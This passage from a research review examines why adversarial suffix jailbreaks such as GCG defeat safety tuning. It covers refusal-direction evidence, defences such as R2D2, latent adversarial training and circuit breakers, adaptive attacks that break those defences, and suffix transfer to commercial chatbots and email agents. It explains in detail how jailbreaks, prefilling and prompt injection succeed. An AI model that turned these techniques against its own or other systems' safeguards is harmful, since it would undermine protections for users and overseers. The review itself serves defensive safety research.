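- how strongly the question activates the refusal direction before any suffix is added
- how far the suffix reduces the activation along that direction, which they call the suffix push
- how far the suffix moves the activations in other directions
- how similar the question is to the one for which the search made the suffix

The table is based on a logistic regression with all four properties. Each value is the number by which the odds of success are multiplied when one property increases by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages. A value of 1 means no effect.

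| Property | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal activation before the suffix | 0.23 | 0.008 | 0.23 | 0.77 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 21 | 32 | 37 | 2.8 |
| Movement in other directions | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| Similarity of the questions | 1.3 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The effect of multiplying the odds by 21 depends on the starting chance of success. For a typical suffix and question on Qwen, the fitted chance of success is about 3%, and one additional standard deviation of push raises it to 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase in push raises the chance only from 0.14% to 0.39%. The regression also explains much less of the variation on Llama 3.2 (about 20%) than on the other three models (49% to 69%).

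The size of the push effect is not very surprising, because Ball and colleagues measured the push just before the response, along a direction that other researchers had selected for its control over refusal. The result largely confirms that this direction controls refusal. It is weaker evidence about which features of a suffix produce the push.

On three models, suffixes transferred less well to questions that strongly activated the refusal direction before a suffix was added, and the effect was by far the largest on Vicuna. This is consistent with the possibility that some models resist suffixes because they start further from complying, whatever kind of text the suffix contains. The researchers also rephrased the questions to change their alignment with the refusal direction. Stronger alignment went with lower success, as expected, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18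 on Llama 3.2.

Similarity between questions was a surprisingly weak predictor of whether a suffix would transfer from one to another. When Ball and colleagues used it as the only predictor, it explained at most 4.8% of the variation if measured from the target model's own activations, and at most 0.6% if measured with a separate model that compares the meaning of sentences. If suffixes mainly added content relevant to a particular request, they should transfer best to similar requests. The weak relation suggests that they act mostly on refusal in general.

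The regression does not include a measure of how readable or probable a suffix is, although 10,000 suffixes per model would allow a fairly direct test of whether refusal is weaker on unnatural text. If it is, stranger suffixes should push harder against the refusal direction, even among suffixes from the same search.

### Whether the model still recognises the harm

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests, which the model is about to refuse, with harmless ones. The direction might therefore represent harm or danger rather than refusal, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. A suffix that suppresses it could work by making the request look harmless to the model, or by stopping the model from refusing a request that its activations still represent as harmful.

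To distinguish how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused, using Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. At the last token of the user's message, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last closing token of the chat template, they grouped by whether the model refused.

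The closing tokens also affect how often models refuse. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, the refusal rate for plain harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% on Llama 2, from 96% to 59% on Llama 3, and from 98% to 81% on Qwen2. This may explain why suffixes act mainly at these tokens.

To test whether the two directions really differ, the researchers followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The right answer is no. Adding the harmfulness direction made the models tend to say yes, whereas adding the refusal direction still produced "No". Without the question, adding either direction can make a model refuse.

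In a suffix attack, the request's tokens come before the suffix, so their activations stay the same. If the model has already encoded the request as harmful at the request's last token, that information is still there, and the suffix can only prevent later tokens from using it. This fits the finding that the closing tokens receive less information from the request during an attack. The closing tokens aren't the only route for information about the request, because the model still answers the particular request it was given.

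Direct evidence on suffixes supports the same conclusion, although some of it is hard to interpret. Arditi and colleagues cite an earlier study, also led by Andy Zou, in which adversarial suffixes did not significantly change a model's representation of harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues tested GCG suffixes, persuasion and handwritten templates, and concluded that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal without fully reversing the model's assessment of harm.

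*From Stories to Features* (2026) examines a wider range of features at the last token before the response. GCG suffixes increased features with labels such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure". So even though an attacked request can resemble a harmless one along the refusal direction, its activations as a whole are different. Steering the models away from these features greatly reduced the attacks' success. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest increases was in a feature for fulfilling requests written in cipher, which might mean the model processes the gibberish somewhat like a Base64 prompt. But these labels are the researchers' interpretations, and a feature for generating harmful content could reflect the answer the model is about to give rather than an assessment of the request.

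*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) studied individual attention heads in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. It started from about 10,000 attacks and kept the 378 for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3 that turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In each model, about twenty heads that normally respond to harmful requests, mostly in early layers, became less active under attack. A similar number, mostly in middle layers, became more active.

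This division partly results from the method, because Yin and colleagues sorted the heads by how they responded to attacks. Their intervention is stronger evidence. Suppressing eight of the weakened heads made Llama 3 answer 95% of the plain requests it had refused, and Llama 2 answer 82%. Suppressing about twenty random heads made them answer only 4% and 10%. Refusal can therefore fail when a few components are suppressed, even if others remain active.

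How much of the harm signal remains is less certain. The average activation along the refusal direction in the middle layers fell to 56% of its normal level on Llama 2 and 72% on Llama 3. But the average leaves out each activation's sign, so activity that opposes refusal would also raise it. Yin and colleagues also show that a detector that uses many of these internal signals can find harmful prompts that the model answers. On one set of adversarial prompts, it raised Gemma-2B's score from 0.27 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. However, they pooled GCG with several readable attacks and don't report the heads' behaviour for GCG alone.

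Pooling matters because different attacks affect the model's internals differently. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three readable or code-based jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it. The table shows its measurements from before each model began to answer.

| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
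| DAN, which assigns the model a persona | Remains | Suppressed |
| PAIR, which rewords the request | Suppressed | Remains |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Under PAIR, the model complied even though the refusal direction was active, so that direction evidently doesn't decide the outcome in every attack. Signals of harm returned once the models started to answer, strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack, but the refusal signal came too late to change the response. A model may therefore fail to detect harm in a request but still detect it in the answer as it writes.

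All these conclusions depend on how well a direction or detector measures harm, and some detectors measure it narrowly. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a detector trained on AdvBench gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful AdvBench requests but only 0.49 to harmful requests with different phrasing from another collection. Training it on a second source raised the 0.49 to 0.89, but also raised the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests it misclassified from 12% to 64%. Such detectors apparently measure, in part, the style of a particular set of requests. A lower score after an attack could therefore reflect a change of wording, and a high score need not mean that the model has a general concept of harm.

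### What recognition means for the safety-tuning explanation

A model that fails to recognise a request as harmful might still have learned a fully general rule to refuse whatever it recognises as harmful. The weakness would then lie in how it processes certain prompts. Models seem to miss the harm when an attack changes the request itself, as CodeAttack does. Judging by the LlamaGuard results, the unusual tokenisations that Geh and colleagues tested probably cause this failure too, but GCG suffixes probably don't.

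If the model recognises the harm and answers anyway, the weak point is the connection between recognition and refusal, which safety tuning is meant to teach. Mismatched generalisation also predicts this failure. The evidence on GCG suffixes favours this explanation, but it is mostly indirect and comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters.

DAN prompts, which are written in ordinary English, also suppress refusal while leaving the harm signal in place. Random suffixes leave refusal largely intact even though they are gibberish. So gibberish isn't necessarily what breaks the connection between the harm signal and refusal. That connection can be weak after safety tuning without being any weaker on unnatural text.

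The internal measurements also don't show how much of the change comes from safety tuning, because the suffix experiments by Arditi and colleagues, Ben-Tov and colleagues, and Ball and colleagues used only tuned models. As with success rates, finding out would require running the same suffixes through versions of the models from before safety tuning.

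## Training models on unnatural inputs

If adversarial suffixes work because safety tuning never covered such strings, adding them to a model's training data should make it resist them, including ones it hasn't seen. Training a model this way tests the cause better than comparing finished models does, because the researcher chooses what changes. Lin and colleagues ran a small test of this kind by training a copy of Vicuna on text with an extra space.

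If safety training on gibberish makes a model resist adversarial suffixes, that alone doesn't confirm the coverage explanation. Extra safety training of any kind might make the model refuse more firmly on all text, which would also defeat some suffixes. The result supports the coverage explanation only if training on gibberish helps more against gibberish than the same amount of training on ordinary text does.

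### Why training on attacks is expensive

Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the current version of the model, pairs the attacks with the responses the developer wants, and updates the model's weights using those pairs. Each round generates new attacks because the old ones may no longer work on the updated model.

For image classifiers, even strong versions of this method use fewer than ten gradient steps to make each attack, but making a GCG suffix takes thousands of runs of the model. Jain and colleagues estimated that attacks on language models take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers, and considered training on optimised suffixes computationally infeasible.

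As a substitute that needed less computation, the researchers mixed harmful prompts written by people into the instruction data for LLaMA-7B. One example in five was a harmful prompt with an apology as the response. Suffixes succeeded on 96% of requests with or without the added prompts. When the researchers instead started from a model that already followed instructions, suffixes still succeeded on 95%. A variant that also penalised harmful answers ruined the model, which repeated words such as "cannot" whatever the prompt.

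This experiment provides little evidence about coverage, because the training data contained no optimised strings and the models barely learned to refuse. They still answered 89% to 94% of harmful requests that had no suffix.

### R2D2

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), a method that trains models on GCG suffixes and reuses the suffixes to keep the computation manageable. The paper also provides a collection of 510 harmful requests and a standard procedure for comparing attacks.

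R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 prompts with adversarial suffixes. At each update, it picks eight, runs GCG on them briefly, and trains the model on the results. The suffixes return to the pool, and GCG improves them further the next time they are picked. R2D2 periodically resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. Generating a new suffix takes about 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so generating eight from scratch for each of the 500 updates would take over 1,300 processor-hours, compared with 128 for the whole R2D2 run.

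The training combines two losses for attacked prompts:

L_away = −log(1 − p(target | prompt))

L_toward = −log p(refusal | prompt)

GCG searches for a suffix that raises the target's probability, and the away loss trains the model to lower it. The loss is 2.30 when a suffix has raised the probability to 0.9, and 0.11 once the model has lowered it to 0.1. The toward loss trains the model to write a fixed refusal instead. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, preserves the model's general ability.

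Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral-7B and compared the resulting model with Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on the same base. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench's 200 standard requests.

| Attack | What it does to the prompt | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| GCG | Adds unreadable text | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| AutoPrompt | Adds unreadable text | 79.5% | 0.0% |
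| Handwritten jailbreaks | Adds readable text | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| AutoDAN | Adds readable text | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| PAIR | Rewords the request | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP, a relative of PAIR | Rewords the request | 83.0% | 76.5% |

R2D2 also protects against new nonsense suffixes. When Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG afresh on the trained model, the search couldn't bring the loss down, so the model had done more than memorise the suffixes in its training pool. AutoPrompt, which wasn't used in training, also failed.

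But R2D2 also resisted AutoDAN and most handwritten jailbreaks, which are readable. The attacks that still worked were mainly those that reword the request. On these figures, R2D2's resistance seems to depend on whether the harmful request keeps its original wording, rather than on whether the added text makes sense. That would fit Chua and colleagues' measurements of PAIR, in which rewording suppressed the model's signal of harm.

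Comparing R2D2 with Zephyr is also a poor way to isolate the effect of the suffixes. Zephyr rarely refused, answering 83% of the plain requests, so R2D2 had to learn to refuse and to handle gibberish at the same time. Zephyr had also been through DPO, unlike R2D2. Training a third model on the same requests without suffixes would have shown how much the gibberish contributed.

R2D2 may also have learned mainly to avoid the particular openings that its away loss penalises, which is narrower than learning to refuse strange prompts. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested this weakness by writing the start of a harmful answer for the model. R2D2 continued with harmful content 46.9% of the time, whereas GCG succeeded against it only 7.8% of the time in the same tests.

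It is unclear how much this training reduces general ability. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues report 6.5 for the standard chat version of Mistral-7B, but Zou, Phan and colleagues report 7.6 for the same model, which would make the loss much larger.

### The missing comparison

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained something close to the missing third model, though they started from Llama-3-8B, which already refused most harmful requests. They fine-tuned it with losses modelled on R2D2's, but used harmful requests in ordinary English with no suffixes. They then trained another version while perturbing its internal activations. The table shows the attack success rates.

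| Attack | Original Llama 3 | Ordinary refusal training | With internal disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Start of a harmful answer supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

Refusal training on ordinary English cut GCG's success rate by four fifths but didn't help against PAIR, whose prompts are readable. If training on prose mainly strengthened refusal on prose, we would expect nearly the reverse. The result also suggests that a model can learn to resist gibberish without being trained on it.

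The figures are less precise than they look. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated from a check by hand that, in some cases, most of the attacks their automatic judge labeled successful may have failed. Such errors matter most when the rates are as low as these. The drop for GCG is large enough that it is probably real, but the rise for PAIR may not be.

### Disturbing activations instead of tokens

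Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's activations directly. Activations are continuous, like pixel values, so training can follow the gradient to an effective attack in far fewer steps than a search over tokens needs.

For each harmful request, the program first looks for a small change δ to the activations of the prompt's tokens that makes a harmful answer more likely:

minimise −log p(harmful answer | request, δ), with the size of δ at most ε

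It then holds δ fixed and updates the model's weights so that the model refuses anyway:

minimise −log p(refusal | request, δ)

The limit ε stops the program from overwriting the request altogether. Sheshadri and colleagues applied such changes at four layers and also disturbed the tokens' embeddings. They report only the combined effect on Llama 3, so the contribution of each part is unknown.

These disturbances don't have to correspond to any actual string. Some of them can't come from a suffix, because a suffix leaves the activations of the request's own tokens unchanged. The training therefore covers a region of internal states around ordinary requests, which researchers hope includes the states that real attacks produce.

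On Llama 3, the disturbances reduced the success of both GCG and PAIR by 77% compared with ordinary refusal training. If they had mainly helped by covering gibberish that ordinary training missed, GCG's success should have fallen more than PAIR's. Because the reductions were equal, the disturbances seem more likely to have strengthened refusal in general, although two attacks on one model are thin evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to break the model by hand, which they found relatively difficult, but they succeeded, in one case with a readable prompt that opens with a friendly greeting.

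Training Llama-2-7B-Chat with this method took 9 times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, whereas R2D2 took 6,558 times as much. To measure needless refusals, the researchers had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones. The original Llama 2 answered 97.6% of these, the version with latent training 96.2%, and the R2D2 version 93.8%. The uncertainties are about two percentage points, so the two defences can't be reliably ranked. After latent training, Llama 3 still answered 99.8%, but its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

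Training a model on disturbances to its embeddings may still leave it vulnerable to attacks made of real tokens. *MixAT* (2025) trains on both, and reports that methods using only one generalise less well to other attacks.

### Circuit breakers

R2D2 and latent adversarial training both teach a model to refuse when something has interfered with its input. Zou, Phan and colleagues' circuit breaker training instead changes the activations a model has while it writes harmful text, so that a harmful answer breaks down even if an attack has got past the refusal.

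The training data includes harmful answers. For models that already refuse, the researchers removed the harmful requests and kept only the answers, because the request would have triggered a refusal. They ran each text through a frozen copy of the original model and through the model in training, then compared the activations:

L = max(0, cosine similarity of the old and new activations)

Suppose an old activation is (3, 4). A new activation of (4, 3) points in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the loss is high. A new activation of (4, −3) is at right angles to the old one, so the loss is zero, and the model has lost the internal state it used to write that text. A second loss keeps activations on harmless conversations close to their original values.

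Zou, Phan and colleagues compared this method with R2D2, using Mistral-7B in both cases.

| Attack | Standard chat version | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Start of a harmful answer supplied | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Optimised embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |

R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it had trained on, and much worse against the other attacks in the table. Circuit breakers thus came close to R2D2's resistance to gibberish without training on any gibberish prompts. On Llama-3-8B, they reduced GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5%.

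The protection circuit breakers provide still depends on which harmful answers the training covers. When the researchers trained on one category of harm and tested on others, the protection depended largely on how close the categories were. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, protected against more kinds of harm than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. A developer still has to decide which answers to include, but doesn't have to anticipate every strange prompt that could lead to them.

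Circuit breakers made models refuse more harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. Scores on general tests fell by less than 1%, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the increase in refusals.

In a related experiment, the researchers left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier to read its activations as it answered. Whenever the classifier detected harm, the system stopped the answer and refused. With the better of two classifiers, GCG's success rate fell from 88.7% to 14.6% on Mistral and from 44.5% to 9.1% on Llama 3. The attacks weren't designed to evade the classifier, so an attacker who tried to evade it would probably succeed more often. Still, during most of these attacks, the unmodified models' activations evidently contained signs of harm that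 the models weren't using to refuse.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found similar signs far into a harmful answer. Inserting the template tokens that normally mark the start of a reply made the signs much clearer, and they became stronger as the answer grew longer. This fits the evidence that the template's closing tokens play a large part in refusal.

### Refusing after the answer has begun

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues tried to repair shallow safety tuning by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. They wrote 256 training examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse immediately; otherwise, it saw between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to refuse from there. The prompts were ordinary requests, but these later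 refusals make the text jump from instructions to an apology in mid-sentence, which no human annotator would naturally write.

To keep the model useful, Qi and colleagues also trained it on its own earlier answers to harmless instructions. In a standard comparison of answer quality, its win rate against a reference model dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The win rate measures general helpfulness and could hide a small rise in needless refusals.

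The training almost eliminated the weakness it targeted. Qi and colleagues gave both models the first 40 tokens of harmful answers to requests from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. The original model continued with harmful content 57.0% of the time, and the retrained one did so 4.5% of the time. GCG's success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench.

Shallow tuning therefore accounts for a good part of GCG's success, but apparently not all of it. If a suffix only changed the opening words, GCG should have worked on the retrained model about as often as a supplied opening did. On HEx-PHI, it worked about four times as often. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* likewise found that a suffix keeps affecting the model even when the agreeing opening is supplied.

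Preference tuning can also extend refusal past the opening of a response. The staged form of DPO in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* suppressed unsafe text well beyond that point and made models more resistant to attacks that supply the opening.

### Later tests with stronger attacks

Researchers usually test a new defence with existing attacks, which don't take the defence into account. An attacker who knows how it works can often do much better, so early results tend to be too optimistic.

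Within weeks of the circuit-breaker paper, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against that paper's models after a few simple changes to an attack on embeddings. The original paper had reported 15.7% and 9.6% for this type of attack. Nobody can type such embeddings into a chat window, and Schwinn cautions that the result may not carry over directly to realistic attacks. But it shows that the models could still produce harmful answers.

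*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, including circuit breakers, with attacks adapted to each one. None proved robust. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had found success rates near zero for the majority. The researchers checked all the attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the scoring. They allowed the attacker a great deal of computation because, in their view, a defence shouldn't count as secure if a day on a GPU cluster can break it.

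Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based searches such as GCG still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work with the text directly, such as having a language model propose prompts and learn from the results. One example they print, from a successful attack on another of the 12 defences, is in fluent English. If fluent attacks like this are the more dangerous ones, a developer who fixes only the weakness to gibberish has solved a fairly small part of the problem.

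Nasr and colleagues class circuit breakers among defences that train on adversarial examples, while Zou, Phan and colleagues present them as an alternative to training on attacks. The difference matters because a failure of circuit breakers shows that changing how a model represents harmful answers doesn't stop a sufficiently strong attacker, but not that training on gibberish fails to generalise.

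### A gap filled or a stronger refusal

Ordinary refusal training, circuit breakers and deeper refusals all made GCG much less effective, even though their training data contained no gibberish prompts. Developers can therefore defend against much of this gibberish without training on it. This counts against the strongest form of the safety-tuning explanation, in which models refuse only within the kinds of text that training covered.

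It doesn't rule out weaker refusal on gibberish. In the earlier toy example, suppose a model has an effective margin of 4 on prose and 2 on gibberish, and a gibberish suffix makes its reference model comply 98% of the time. The tuned model then complies 87% of the time. If new training on prose adds 4 to both margins, the suffix works only 11% of the time. The model would look fixed on most tests, even though its margin is still 2 lower on gibberish than on prose.

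R2D2 shows that training on suffixes can defeat new ones, but the same training also taught the model to refuse plain requests and protected it against some readable attacks. These results are consistent with a general strengthening of refusal, perhaps with some additional protection against gibberish. The results from the classifiers that read activations suggest that a repair may also work by making the model refuse more reliably when it recognizes a harmful request, whatever the prompt looks like.

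A cleaner experiment would start from one model that already refuses plain requests reliably. Researchers would train one copy to refuse harmful requests followed by optimised gibberish, and another to refuse the same requests followed by readable attacks found by an equally thorough search. Both copies would get the same number of examples and the same refusals. Researchers would then test both on new attacks of each kind. If the copy trained on gibberish resisted new gibberish much better than the other copy, the likely reason would be that its training had covered such inputs. If the two did about equally well, the training would have strengthened refusal in general.

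## Observations of deployed chat systems

Outsiders can't retrain commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude or read their activations. They can only send prompts and see the replies. Filters before or after the model may also affect those replies, and researchers rarely know which filters a company uses.

### Transfer in 2023

Zou and colleagues sent 388 harmful requests to five commercial models, using suffixes they had optimised on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco. The table shows the percentage of requests each model answered.

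| Addition to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

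The bottom row gives an attacker four chances per request. With one short suffix, no model answered even half of the requests.

PaLM-2, a Google model, had a further disadvantage because Zou and colleagues generated eight answers from it for each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. They set the GPT and Claude models to give only their most probable answer. A rate of 36.1% over eight answers means that between 5.4% and 36.1% of individual answers complied. The lower figure applies if every request was equally likely to succeed, and the higher one if some requests always succeeded and the rest never did. PaLM-2 may therefore have been harder to break than GPT-4, even though its rate in the bottom row is higher.

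### Why the rates don't rank the models' tuning

Claude 2 answered far fewer requests with adversarial suffixes than GPT-3.5 did, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's RLHF generalised better than OpenAI's, because the transfer rate depends on the suffix as well as the target model. Claude Instant 1 answered 2.6% of requests with a suffix optimised on Vicuna and 37.6% with one optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, although its tuning was the same in both tests. Some of this difference may be chance, since the tests used only three short suffixes in all.

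The search can also fit a suffix too closely to the models it runs on. In one search, transfer to commercial models improved during the first half and then declined, even though the loss on the open models was still falling slightly.

Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may have made GPT-3.5 an easy target. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and research on image classifiers had already found that attacks transfer better between models related in this way. Zou and colleagues proposed testing this explanation by distilling Claude and GPT-4 too. They report that suffixes from LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers transferred better than those from their other source models. But this result is averaged over several targets, so it doesn't show whether Claude itself became easier to attack.

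Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a more direct test on open models. They trained a student model on a target model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, plus 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. In one of three pairs, the student was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Gemma-2-27B. They used GCG to find suffixes that worked on the student before and after this training, then tried those suffixes on the target.

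Suffixes from the trained student transferred better in all three pairs, even though the target hadn't changed and the student had never seen the target's answers to harmful requests. The training also made the two models represent harmless prompts more similarly. Angell and colleagues compared which prompts were closest together in each model, and the overlap between Qwen and Gemma rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Fine-tuning in general might explain part of the improved transfer. Training a student on an unrelated model's answers could test this.

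Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in how models represent text, and not merely because safety training fails to generalise out-of-distribution. Their experiment supports their account of why suffixes transfer between models better than it supports their claim about safety training. Similar representations can explain why a suffix made for one model works on another, but the second model might still fail because its safety tuning never covered such strings.

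Filters complicate the comparison further. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat website often returned nothing, apparently because a filter had rejected the prompt before it reached the model. The API, the interface for programmers, had no such filter. For the table, they set Claude's sampling temperature to zero, which normally requires the API, so the filter may have had little effect on the 2.1% result. In one demonstration, they got past Claude 2's defences by starting with a word game that replaced key terms in the request.

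Later tests are also hard to interpret, because a company can block a known string without changing how its model responds to a new one. Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and expected their printed examples to stop working. Meade and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from their own tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because they didn't know whether OpenAI had patched the models or what filters and system prompts it used.

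OpenAI doesn't seem to have blocked adversarial suffixes for every model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports that GPT-3.5 still answered 98.3% of harmful requests with GCG suffixes in its 2026 tests.

### When the model asks what the user means

Joining the three suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6%, but lowered it on GPT-4 from 29.1% to 24.2%. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4 more often failed to parse prompts with the longer string, so it returned requests for clarification.

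An attack success rate counts a clarifying question as a failed attack, just like a refusal, even though the model hasn't refused. Suppose GPT-4 asked for clarification on 40% of requests with the long suffix and on none with the short one (both numbers are invented). It would then have refused 71% of requests with the short suffix and only 36% with the long one. The attack would appear weaker with the long suffix, even though GPT-4 refused about half as often.

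Asking for clarification may be a sensible response to gibberish, and it keeps harmful information from the user, but it isn't evidence that the model's refusals extend to such text. To study whether they do, researchers would need to report refusals, answers and requests for clarification separately.

### Transfer to newer models

Gibberish suffixes optimised on small open models now rarely work on leading commercial ones. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, in the same tests as the GPT-3.5 result, GCG suffixes succeeded 12.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 1.3% against Claude Sonnet 4. Repeated attempts raised these rates only to 15% and 2%. Claude Sonnet 4 was less resistant to another attack in the comparison, which reached 44% with repeated attempts.

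In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested whether attacks transfer to models that act as agents, for example by reading and sending email. They hid a malicious instruction in material the agent would read and used GCG to surround it with optimised tokens. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the instruction. They optimised the tokens on Qwen3-4B and kept cases where the attack had worked on that model at least once.

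| Model | Tokens made for one task | Tokens made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The attack kept much of its effectiveness within the Qwen family, even on a model almost sixty times as large, but mostly failed on models from other families. This fits the finding that transfer depends on how similar the models are. The result is only indirect evidence about refusal, because the agent had to ignore an instruction from an untrusted source, not refuse a harmful request from its user.

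Readable attacks did somewhat better on GPT-5, where TAP, the relative of PAIR, succeeded in nearly 5% of runs. But TAP could test its attempts on GPT-5 itself, while GCG needs a model's weights and had to use Qwen instead. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 resists gibberish attacks better than readable ones.

In another test, *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered none of the harmful requests under transferred GCG suffixes or the readable attacks PAIR and TAP. Because all three rates were zero, they can't show whether refusal is weaker on one kind of text than the other. The strongest version of the paper's own attack, which searches for prompts that preserve a chosen meaning, had a success rate of 18.7%.

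Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from 2025. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on two of these newer models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly worked any more, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. Disguised requests are closer to Base64 prompts than to adversarial suffixes.

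### Reasoning before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This makes a suffix harder to find, because the opening words that GCG targets may come after more than a thousand tokens of reasoning. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) considered it infeasible to include all that reasoning in the search, so it had GCG aim for a harmful answer where the reasoning should begin. If such an attack fails, the model may have reasoned its way to a refusal, or the search may have been too limited.

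*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks by OpenAI researchers on the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, with full access to their weights. One attack optimised embeddings, which are even further from ordinary text than a GCG suffix. The researchers placed the embeddings between two markers, and the model had to solve a maths problem while ignoring anything between them. They searched for embeddings that would make the model produce a particular wrong answer, using a target that included samples of the model's own reasoning.

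With no limit on the size of the embeddings, the attack soon succeeded almost every time. When the researchers kept them to a normal size, more reasoning generally made the attack less successful, although enough embeddings could still overcome the extra reasoning. OpenAI hadn't trained the models against these attacks. Reasoning can therefore help a model follow a rule on input very unlike its training data, at least when the rule is as clear as "ignore this text".

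The results for harmful requests were less consistent. Human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to jailbreak o1-preview at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. But when another model rewrote the requests, the attack succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity, because many of the rewritten requests no longer showed harmful intent and answering them might not have violated OpenAI's rules.

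Reasoning may also help less when a model can't make sense of the input. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that extra computation protects a model more when the model's training data resembles the parts of the attack. The researchers tested this on models that read images. Each image contained text the model was supposed to ignore, and a gradient-based attack altered the pixels to make the model repeat it. They measured the attacker's loss after 300 steps, with and without a written warning to ignore the text.

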